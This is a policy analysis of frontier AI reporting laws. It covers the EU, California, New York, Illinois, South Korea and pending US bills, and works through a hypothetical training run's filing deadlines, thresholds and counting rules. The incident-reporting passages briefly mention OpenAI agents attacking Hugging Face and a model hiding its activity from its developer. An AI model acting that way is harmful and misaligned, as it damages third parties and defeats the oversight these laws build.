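Both the House bill and Anthropic's draft would override state rules on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Whitford (2026) reported in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors narrowed their override after critics said the June draft went too far. The summary from Trahan's office names the Californian, New York and Illinois acts as the clause's targets, although it describes a ban on "new substantive obligations", which might seem to spare laws already in force.

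State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers over violations, though the US Attorney General could take over a case. State laws that apply to every kind of business would still apply. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, so the override probably wouldn't prevent a similar case.

Large developers would have at least a year after enactment before they needed a federal framework, but the summary doesn't mention any delay in the override. If the override took effect at once, the state duties to publish and follow a framework could end a year before the federal requirement began.

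Anthropic's position on state legislation has been unclear. In June, it wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. Its autumn draft would override state and local rules in the three areas, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. In proposals published on 30 November, Amodei asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, InfoCom reports. That is difficult to reconcile with the draft unless Anthropic has changed it.

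Amodei's November proposals would also go further than the draft as reported. He wants risk assessments to cover training inside the company, evaluators to have the same access as employees, and developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Evaluators with that access would presumably know about a large training run before it started. InfoCom doesn't mention any duty to tell the government about such a run.

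### The Senate proposals

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a much stricter system in September 2025. Their bill would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department could ask for a model's code, training data, weights and details of its training, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. The developer couldn't deploy the model until it had complied. It would be fined $1 million a day for deploying the model before then, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025).

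Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". That seems a fair description of a rule that keeps a model off the market until officials are satisfied. Supporters would reply that a report sent after release can't prevent harm the release has already caused. The bill would also let one government department obtain the weights of several companies' best models. The department would need much better security for them than the emailed notices that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024.

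The Senate leaders' draft may have better prospects, because Thune is the majority leader. In July 2026, Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the talks on hold. In September, Semafor described the draft as the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027 and reported that the senators might introduce it as early as the following week. Cruz, a Texas Republican, said it would deal with catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. The senators hadn't released a text by September and don't appear to have introduced the bill since, so it isn't known whether it would use a compute threshold or require any reports.

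## One training run under every law

Suppose an American company earned $2 billion in 2026 and has never trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. On 1 February 2027, it decides to train one with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Training starts on 1 March, staff begin using the model on 1 June, and the company releases it everywhere on 1 September. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and some of the project's engineers work in New York and Illinois. The dates assume that the laws stay as they were in December 2026 and that Congress passes none of the pending bills.

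### When the run crosses each threshold

The company uses 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation:

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

4 × 10^19 × 86,400 seconds = 3.456 × 10^24 FLOP per day

Dividing each total by the daily figure gives the crossing dates:

- 10^25 ÷ (3.456 × 10^24) = 2.9 days, so the run passes the EU threshold on day 3, which is 3 March
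- 10^26 ÷ (3.456 × 10^24) = 28.9 days, so it passes the threshold used in South Korea and the three states on day 29, which is 29 March
- 3 × 10^26 ÷ (3.456 × 10^24) = 86.8 days, so training ends on day 87, which is 26 May

These dates depend on chip utilisation. At 35% utilisation, the run wouldn't pass 10^26 operations until 3 April. Few of the company's deadlines would move, because most depend on its decisions, not on the operation count.

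### February and March: the notice, the frameworks and registration

The EU's two-week notice is due first. If the European Commission considers that the company knew the model would meet the threshold when it made its decision on 1 February, the notice is due by 15 February. If the two weeks start only when the run crosses 10^25 FLOP, it is due by 17 March. The earlier date is much safer, because the company chose a compute total 30 times the threshold and can hardly claim that it was waiting to see whether the run would get that far.

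The notice includes the compute estimate, 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and the calculation behind it. The company could also argue in the notice that the model poses no systemic risk, but that argument would probably fail because the estimate is 30 times the threshold.

If the company gives notice on 15 February, it must confirm its safety framework under the Code by 15 March and give the AI Office access by 22 March. If it waits until 17 March, those dates become 14 and 21 April.

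In California and New York, the company becomes a large frontier developer on 1 March, when it starts a run it intends to take past 10^26 operations. It must publish a frontier AI framework by that day, because neither state gives new large developers extra time. One framework should satisfy both laws if it is detailed enough for New York's.

The company should also register in New York and Illinois by 1 March, since some of its engineers develop the model there. If all the work took place elsewhere, the company could wait to register until it first used or released the model in those states.

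The company could make a weak argument that even 1 March is too early. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and this model won't reach that total until 29 March. But the act also classes a company as a frontier developer based on the compute it intends to use, which would make little sense if every duty began only after the model crossed the threshold. The argument is a little stronger in Illinois, whose definition leaves out intent. Even there, gaining four weeks would not justify risking a possible fine of $1,000 a day in each state for registering late.

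On 29 March, the model also passes South Korea's threshold. If it meets the technology and risk conditions as well, the company must submit its safety results to the ministry, though no published rule sets a deadline.

### What each government would know when training ends

On 26 May, the company has a finished model that no outsider has used. If it has met every deadline and had no incidents, the governments hold the following:

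- **European Commission:** the size of the run, the method behind the estimate and the company's general safety framework, but no results from testing the finished model
- **New York and Illinois:** who owns the company, where its offices are and whom to contact, but nothing about the model or its training compute
- **California:** no filings at all, though officials can read the framework on the company's website
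- **South Korea:** probably nothing, unless the company has chosen to submit early results
- **US federal government:** nothing from any mandatory report

So only the Commission knows from a legally required filing that a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP has taken place. An official in Albany could see the company on New York's list of registered developers and infer that it had trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, but couldn't tell whether training was still under way or how far above the threshold it would go.

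### June to September: internal use and release

The company begins using the model internally on 1 June. It must explain in its framework how it reviews risks before extensive internal use, so it should have an assessment by then. New York's deadline for summarising that assessment is 30 July, 30 days after the quarter ends, under guidance described in the National Law Review.

California and Illinois require summaries every three months but don't say when the first period begins. If the company counts from 1 June, its first summaries are due on 1 September, the day it releases the model. It could instead follow New York's schedule in all three states if the Illinois agency agrees and the company notifies California in writing. Officials in all three states would then get a summary a month before release.

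The EU could require a full report earlier than planned. If the company uses the model to run part of a service it sells in Europe, the Commission may treat that as placing the model on the market, and the Model Report would be due on 1 June. If staff use the model only for research, the report is due on 1 September. With the Code's extension, the company could submit the full version as late as 22 September.

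The company must publish its transparency report by 1 September, including the risk summaries required of large developers. Lawyers have disagreed on whether Illinois requires this report in 2027. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, said that transparency reporting would begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the 2028 date only for the framework and the audit. The text of the act supports the second reading, because the provisions on the framework and the audit specify a 2028 start and the provision on transparency reports does not, so the reporting duty begins when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The company already has to publish the report for California and New York, and Illinois additionally requires only that the risk summaries be machine-readable.

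Under the June 2026 executive order, the company could volunteer the model for federal testing up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners. If the partners get it on 1 September with everyone else, the government's access could begin on 2 August. But if the company gives it to power companies or banks in August to help them strengthen their defences, that would probably count as deployment under state law, because they would be using the model and not mainly evaluating it. The transparency report would then be due in August.

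In South Korea, the company would be prudent to submit the safety results by 1 September. Because it has $2 billion in revenue, it also needs a representative in the country by the time it serves Korean users, unless it already has an office there.

Some duties continue after release. From 1 January 2028, the company must have a framework that meets Illinois's law, and it must hire its first auditor that year. It must submit its first regular update to the EU Model Report by 1 March 2028 and renew its Illinois registration on that date. Its New York registration lasts until 1 March 2029 unless its details change first.

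Incident reports could be due at any point. The state reports are confidential, but each state must publish anonymised totals. California's and New York's totals for 2027 are due from 1 January 2028, and Illinois's first report is due by 1 January 2029.

### What the Commerce Department would have received

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in 2024 never took effect, so this part of the example is hypothetical. The company would have had nothing to report on 15 January 2027, because it hadn't yet decided to do the run. Its first notice would have been due on 15 April, 45 days after training began and 17 days after the run passed 10^26 operations. By then, the EU would have had the company's notice for at least four weeks.

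BIS would then have sent its detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. If BIS had sent the questions on 15 April, it would have had the answers by 15 May, 11 days before training ended. If it had sent them after 26 April, the answers could have arrived after training had ended. If the company had no further activity to report, its last quarterly confirmation would have been due on 15 January 2029.

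If the company had settled its plans slightly earlier, by 15 January, it would have had to notify BIS that day, 45 days before training began.

The computing cluster would not have needed a separate notice. The proposal in the Federal Register covered only clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second, and this cluster's maximum is exactly 10^20 (100,000 × 10^15). With one more chip, it would have been covered if the connections between its machines were also fast enough.

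### A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP

If the company plans a smaller run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, training takes 14.5 days and ends on 15 March. The run still passes 10^25 FLOP on 3 March, so the EU deadlines stay the same. If the company counted its two weeks from the crossing, its notice could arrive on 17 March, two days after training finished.

The company owes no reports to California, New York or Illinois. South Korea's safety duty doesn't apply either, and the BIS rule wouldn't have required a notice. The model could still qualify for the voluntary federal review, which depends on how well it can carry out cyber operations.

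If the company later trained a larger model, it would become a frontier developer, but it still would not have to report incidents involving the smaller one. California encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller general models, according to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, an online legal database. Illinois has the same provision, but New York's act has no equivalent.

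### Revenue of $100 million

A company with $100 million in revenue would need outside money for the original run. The run takes about 208 million chip-hours, which would cost around $417 million at $2 each. The company still becomes a frontier developer on 1 March, but not a large frontier developer.

The developer doesn't have to register, publish a framework, send summaries about internal use or, in Illinois, pay for an audit. On 1 September, it publishes a transparency report without the risk summaries. It must report incidents, but if it doesn't, none of the three states can seek the civil penalty in their frontier AI laws.

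The smaller company's EU filings are the same, but it risks a larger share of its revenue in fines. The original company can be fined up to 3% of turnover, or $60 million. For the smaller company, 3% would be only $3 million, so the maximum is the fixed alternative of €15 million, which is more than 15% of its annual revenue.

South Korea's safety duty applies regardless of revenue. The company would fall below the worldwide revenue test, so it might no longer need a representative there, though it could still need one because of its Korean sales or users. Revenue wouldn't have affected the BIS notice.

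### A model kept for internal use

If the original company uses the model from 1 June but never releases it, no transparency report is ever due. Giving a university laboratory access to the model might require a report in California or New York but not in Illinois, which exempts access given mainly for research as well as for development or evaluation.

The registrations, frameworks, internal-use summaries and incident reports remain. New York would still receive a summary by 30 July, which might be the most informative document any American government received about this model. The public could read the company's framework without learning that the model existed.

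In the EU, whether the company owed a notice depends largely on when it decided against a release. If, until August, it planned to sell the model in Europe, its notice was already due. If it always planned to use the model only for research, it apparently owed no notice. It might still owe a notice and a Model Report if it used the model to provide a service to Europeans. It is unclear whether South Korea's rules apply, because they cover AI systems and don't clearly address models that stay in-house.

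BIS would have received the same notice and answers as before, since its proposal depended on training and not on release.

### Crossing 10^26 through later reinforcement learning

In the last variation, the company plans only 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training, which ends on 24 March. On 15 June, after its staff find the model disappointing, the company decides to add 4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. This starts on 1 July at the same speed. Cumulative compute passes 10^26 FLOP on 6 July and reaches 1.2 × 10^26 on 12 July.

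The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out a test based on intended compute, and New York's test is the same. The company therefore arguably becomes a frontier developer in both states on 15 June, when it makes the decision, although it performs no additional computation that day. It would need its framework ready immediately. In Illinois, it could argue that it becomes a frontier developer on 6 July.

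If managers had planned the reinforcement learning in February, the state duties would have begun on 1 March, even though the computation would have been the same.

The delay also means that officials may not see the summary of risks from internal use before release. If the company first assesses those risks for the improved model in July, New York's deadline for the summary is 30 October, almost two months after the public gets the model. The transparency report is still due on 1 September.

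The EU notice was due in February or March because pre-training alone exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 doesn't require a second notice when total compute grows by half, though the Model Report would have to describe the additional training. South Korea counts cumulative compute, so the model reaches its threshold on 6 July. The BIS proposal didn't specify whether to add up successive runs, so it might not have covered the model at all.

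### The filings compared

The dates and penalties apply to the original company. State-law penalties are maximum civil penalties per violation unless otherwise noted in the entry.

| Filing | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Contents | Public or confidential | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Knowing that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP, or passing it | 15 February 2027; 17 March if counted from the crossing | European Commission | Compute estimate and method | Confidential | $60 million | In force |
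| EU safety framework | Notifying the Commission | 15 March; access for the AI Office by 22 March | AI Office | Risk processes, capability tiers and forecasts | Confidential; summary published if necessary | None for missing the Code's date; $60 million for breaching the Act | Voluntary code in use |
| EU Model Report | Placing the model on the market | 1 September; 22 September with an extension | AI Office | Design, test results, safeguards and justification for release | Confidential; summary published if necessary | Same as for the safety framework | Voluntary code in use |
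| EU serious incident report | Learning of the model's involvement | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Events, harm and response | Confidential | $60 million for undue delay under the Act | Duty in force; the fixed deadlines come from the Code |
| State frontier AI framework | Being a large frontier developer | 1 March in California and New York; 1 January 2028 in Illinois | The public | Approach to catastrophic risk | Public, with redactions | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | California in force; New York starts in 2027 and Illinois in 2028 |
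| State registration | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York or Illinois | 1 March | DIGIT in New York; emergency management agency in Illinois | Names, addresses, owners and contacts | List of companies public | $1,000 a day in each state | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Summary of internal-use assessments | Assessing catastrophic risk from internal use | 30 July in New York; every three months in California and Illinois | Cal OES, DIGIT and the Illinois agency | Summary of any assessment | Confidential | Same as for the state framework | California in force; others start 1 January 2027 |
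| State transparency report | Release | 1 September | The public | Uses, restrictions and risk summaries | Public, with redactions | Same as for the state framework | California in force; others start 1 January 2027 |
| State critical safety incident report | Discovery in California; determination or reasonable belief in New York; reasonable belief in Illinois | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are at risk | Cal OES, DIGIT, and the Illinois agency and Attorney General | Date, description and reasons the incident qualifies | Confidential; anonymised totals published | Same as for the state framework | California in force; others start 1 January 2027 |
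| Illinois audit report | Being a large frontier developer in 2028 | Hire an auditor in 2028; publish within 30 days of receiving the report | The public, the agency and the Attorney General | Compliance, deviations and internal controls | Public, with redactions | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations | Starts 1 January 2028 |
| South Korean safety results | Passing 10^26 FLOP and meeting the technology and risk conditions | No fixed date | Minister of Science and ICT | Risks, safeguards and incident plans | No apparent duty to publish | 30 million won, after defying an order | In force; enforcement suspended until at least 22 January 2027 |
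| Federal model review | Company's choice | Access from 2 August at the earliest | US federal government | Access to the model | Classified testing | None | Voluntary |
| BIS quarterly notice (hypothetical) | Conducting or planning a run above 10^26 operations | 15 April; answers 30 days after BIS's questions | BIS | Planned activities, then security and test results | Confidential | Civil or criminal penalties | Never adopted |

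## Does a common threshold matter if the duties differ?

South Korea and the three US states all use a threshold of 10^26 operations, so the run in the previous section crossed it in all four places on the same day. None of the four governments learned the size of the run as a result. Only the European Commission did, and it uses a different threshold. A common threshold doesn't by itself give governments the same information, but it might still be worth having, particularly if they later want to do more than collect reports.

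### The case for one number

If every government used the same figure, they would be supervising mostly the same models. A developer could work out once whether the rules applied to it, and officials comparing reports from two countries would know that the models were of similar size. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new national and international institutions, claims that 10^26 FLOP "has emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny". That overstated the agreement, since the EU had already chosen 10^25, but South Korea, New York and Illinois have since adopted 10^26.

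Under that proposal, only developers that submitted to oversight could train potentially risky frontier models. The threshold would determine who needs permission to train, so it would be important for countries to agree on it. They are far from agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals related to international AI agreements, four of which give thresholds. Those four would prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Three of them would also require licensing or monitoring at lower levels, starting at between 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP.

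If one country banned runs above 10^24 FLOP and its neighbour allowed them up to 10^27, a developer could cross the border to use up to a thousand times as much compute. Reporting duties give developers much less reason to move. A company that spends over $100 million on a run won't relocate it to avoid sending a short notice, and moving wouldn't help much, because the EU and New York rules also apply to foreign companies that offer their models in those places.

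A common threshold also saves developers little work, because a developer that has estimated its training compute can compare the result with two thresholds almost as easily as with one. Most of the work is in deciding which operations to count, and governments could agree on how to count them while keeping different thresholds.

A shared threshold also has a disadvantage. If a capable model stays just under it, every government misses the model. At present, the EU's lower threshold covers some models that the US states and South Korea leave out.

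### How many models lie in between?

The most detailed public count comes from Epoch AI, whose mid-2025 list has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's best estimates put 23 between the two thresholds and only two above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26). Epoch gives no figure for the other eight, which include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

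All 12 developers on the list had at least one model in the gap. Eight had no model that Epoch either placed above 10^26 or left without a figure: Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and Zhipu AI. For these eight, the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 decided whether a compute threshold applied at all. Mistral is based in France, which has pressed for a higher EU threshold.

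These numbers are rough. When a developer hasn't disclosed enough about a model, Epoch infers the compute from its test scores. In tests on models whose compute Epoch knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25, so an error of that size could put the true total at 1.4 × 10^26, above the US threshold. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts placed recent OpenAI models above that threshold. Epoch also found 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 but that could be above it.

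The list is well over a year old, and the numbers have probably changed more at the higher threshold than at the lower one. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80 depending on investment and how many companies keep up. The projection counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one. If the central figure is right, about as many models will exceed the New York and Illinois threshold when those laws take effect as exceeded the EU's in mid-2025.

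In 2024, Heim and Koessler described models from 10^26 to 10^27 operations as above the frontier and the most important to cover, because they might have unprecedented capabilities. If the leading models now use about 10^27, as David Sacks says, a model in the gap between 10^25 and 10^26 has 1% to 10% of their compute and is much less likely to do something no earlier model could. The gap still matters for the regulator's workload. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Tens of models are expected above 10^25, so the unit has about one person per model. That is a good practical argument for raising the EU's threshold so that the staff can concentrate on the larger models.

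The main argument against California's higher threshold is that small models can be dangerous, and DeepSeek is the best-known example. The Carnegie Endowment notes that DeepSeek's latest models would fall outside California's law, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Epoch's list of models above 10^25, the EU's threshold, has no DeepSeek models either, so adopting the EU's figure would have covered many more companies and apparently still missed DeepSeek.

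A common threshold would also be hard to maintain. Epoch's central projection assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about 18 months. The European Commission can amend its threshold through a delegated act and the Korean government can amend its own by decree, while California's officials can only recommend a change to the legislature. Governments that started with the same threshold could have different ones within a few years, unless they all agreed to leave it unchanged as it went out of date.

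### The same number can select different models

Suppose the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26 operations. A developer uses 7 × 10^25 on pre-training, 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^25 to generate training data that it keeps private.

| Counting rule | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, as Heim and Koessler recommended | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| California, if generating data doesn't count | 9 × 10^25 | No |
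| California, if generating data does count | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| EU guidelines | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| South Korea's draft notice | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

The model would exceed the threshold in the EU and South Korea, but perhaps not in California. Developers increasingly use other models to generate training data, so the lack of a California rule on such data could affect real cases. The European Commission also accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30%, which adds uncertainty.

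The EU's AI Act counts floating-point operations toward its threshold, while California's law also counts integer operations. Heim and Koessler advised the EU to write "operations" instead, partly so that its threshold would still match the American one if developers switched number formats. The mismatch makes little difference while nearly all training uses floating-point arithmetic, but it would be easier to fix now than after a dispute arises.

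Common counting rules would remove these differences, but not those caused by the states' revenue test or South Korea's extra conditions. A start-up with a very large training run and little revenue might have to give the EU a full Model Report but California only a page or two of product information.

California's legislators changed the requirements and penalties in SB 53 without changing its compute threshold. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), late amendments raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company with $300 million in revenue went from the full set of duties to the shorter one, even though its training runs were the same size as before. The committee's list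 of amendments includes no change to the 10^26 figure.

### Would California learn more with a lower threshold?

In the worked example, the difference in what the two governments know comes entirely from the duties, because the run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is well above both thresholds. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, the company would still have known in February that the run would cross it, and the Commission would still have received its notice by mid-February. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, it would still receive no notice, because its law doesn't require one.

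Incident reporting is similar. A late amendment to California's bill limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a California official said the attack fell short of the state's definition. A lower compute threshold wouldn't have changed his conclusion, but the wider definition in the federal FRONTIER Act probably would have made the attack reportable.

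The threshold does matter for smaller models. A developer would have to tell the Commission about a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but not any American state. The threshold also matters because even a demanding duty produces no reports if no model is covered. South Korea asks for the results of an operator's whole risk management process, far more than the states ask for in advance, but its ministry said in January that no existing model was covered. For now, the ministry may be missing more information because of the conditions attached to the threshold than because of any gap in the duty.

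Developers subject to the same threshold and the same duty can still disclose different amounts of information. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported in March that some smaller providers had been forthcoming with the AI Office, while larger ones had hesitated to share information and had held back even in the training data summaries that the Act requires. The Commission couldn't fine anyone for this then but can now, and the companies may have become more open since. Still, the episode suggests that agreeing on a threshold is one of the easier parts of getting information from developers.

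### Should capability decide instead?

Some researchers think the debate over threshold numbers gives compute too much importance. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that the thresholds then in use would probably fail to reduce risk. Hooker added that no deployed model then met the 10^26 threshold in the US order, so the rule covered only hypothetical future systems. That objection is now out of date, since Grok-3 became the first model in Epoch's data to pass 10^26 in February 2025 and others have followed.

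Her broader objection has become stronger, mainly because developers now get better answers by running models for longer after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. None of the laws counts this computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take only 10^24 in another that uses more computation when it is run.

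That example is only illustrative, and the effect has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* expects gains to level off until researchers find ways to use the extra computation, so a developer couldn't expect an old model to make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase. But the example involves a hundredfold reduction, and a tenfold one would cover the whole gap between the EU and US thresholds. Counting the computation used after release wouldn't be a simple solution, because the total would depend on what each customer did with the model.

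Developers largely agree with Heim and Koessler that compute is a crude measure of risk but good enough to pick out models for a closer look. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls compute "at best" a first filter in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It warns that a compute threshold can miss small dangerous models and overwhelm evaluators with large harmless ones.

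How much these errors matter depends on what a developer has to do after crossing the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this point about registration, where a badly set threshold means that some companies fill in unnecessary forms, but the government still gets a much better view of the industry. A rule that stopped companies from releasing models would need a more careful test. Heim and Koessler argue that, all else being equal, stricter requirements should come with a higher threshold.

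By that standard, the current laws look backwards, because the EU has a lower threshold than the American states but imposes heavier duties. Heim and Koessler defended the EU's approach because providers can argue that a model poses no systemic risk, and because the Code of Practice could reserve the strictest safeguards for models that turn out to need them. That is a reasonable defence of the safeguards, but a provider still has to assess a model thoroughly before it can show that the model needs few of them.

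A two-level arrangement would fit the principle better. Developers could send a short notice for any model above 10^25, and a full report only for models that are much larger or that score high on tests of dangerous capabilities. The EU already has some of the powers this would need. The European Commission can designate a model even below the compute threshold, and it says in preliminary guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in that decision.

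Capability tests can't replace advance notice of a training run, because they need a model to test. If governments want to hear about large runs beforehand, compute is still the most practical thing to ask about.

### Can one document satisfy several laws?

Developers care less about thresholds than about how many documents they have to write. One frontier AI framework should be enough for the three states. A framework for the EU's Code of Practice covers many of the same subjects, but it must also forecast when the company will reach the next capability tier, which California doesn't require.

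The two also differ on which risks to cover. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the document at issue in the California dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, tracks three kinds of capability, according to Rijo: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The first two largely match two of the Code's four compulsory risks, although the Code also includes radiological and nuclear threats. Self-improvement covers only part of what the Code means by loss of control, though the framework also has safeguards against a model that misbehaves. Rijo lists no category that matches the fourth risk, the manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

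California's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out manipulation, so OpenAI could have a framework that is adequate in California and still need to add to it for the EU. The extra work isn't enormous. OpenAI could put everything in one document, send that to the AI Office, and publish a redacted version for the states.

Combining the European and Californian material in one document creates a legal risk. California requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so each additional promise in a combined document could become another way to break the law there. A cautious lawyer would probably keep the European material separate, or mark clearly which parts make up the Californian framework. The developer can still reuse the underlying work. For example, it can test once whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, then use the result in both a Model Report and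 a state transparency report.

Reuse saves developers work but does little to help officials compare companies. Anthropic sorts models by AI Safety Levels, OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical" thresholds, and Google DeepMind has five Critical Capability Levels. An official who reads all three frameworks can't easily tell whether OpenAI's "High" in cybersecurity is stricter than the nearest Google level. A common compute threshold would only help the official choose which frameworks to read.

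### Aligning the reports instead

Governments could keep their own thresholds and agree on what a report contains. Financial regulators have tried this. In April 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, published the *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange*, or FIRE, a common set of fields that banks and other financial firms can use to report operational failures, including cyberattacks. An international bank may have to report the same failure to several regulators, much as an AI developer would have to report one incident to three states. A shared format lets the bank write most of the report once.

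Something similar looks feasible for AI incidents. Reports under the EU's Code need much more detail than California's, so a developer could adapt its European report for California in a few minutes, adding a line about whether the incident involved internal use. The AI Office, which has been trying to assemble an overall picture from individual reports, could also count incidents more easily if every company described them in the same way.

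The format would also be useful in places without frontier AI laws. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and his co-authors expect many governments to want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders, even if they don't copy the rest of California's system. If those governments adopted the existing format, they wouldn't have to design their own, and developers wouldn't have to learn another one.

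FIRE also shows the limits of a common format. The Financial Stability Board can't make law, so each regulator decides whether to adopt the format and how much of it to use. Each also still decides which incidents firms must report, and how soon. The same would be true for AI. Even if California and the EU had used the same form, the Hugging Face attack wouldn't have been reportable in California.

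Finance is also an easier place to start than AI. Banks have long reported failures to their supervisors, and most of those failures, such as a crashed payment system, are familiar. Nobody has agreed on terms for describing a model that hides its activity from its developer. But only a few companies train the largest AI models, so officials could get most of them to agree on a form without a large international negotiation.

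Aligning deadlines would be a separate step and would mostly benefit governments. A developer that operates everywhere already has to meet the shortest applicable deadline, so a common one would save it little effort. A common deadline would let California, which now allows 15 days, receive reports at the same time as New York. The governments would also have to agree on when the period starts.

For training runs, the most useful common field would be a breakdown of compute. A developer could report separately the compute it used, or expects to use, for pre-training, for reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning, and for generating private data. In the earlier example, the entries would be 7 × 10^25, 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25. Each government could add up the parts its law counts and compare the total with its own threshold. The EU could ask for the breakdown through its existing notice,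 since the Commission already wants providers to explain how they estimated their compute. The American states would first have to require a notice.
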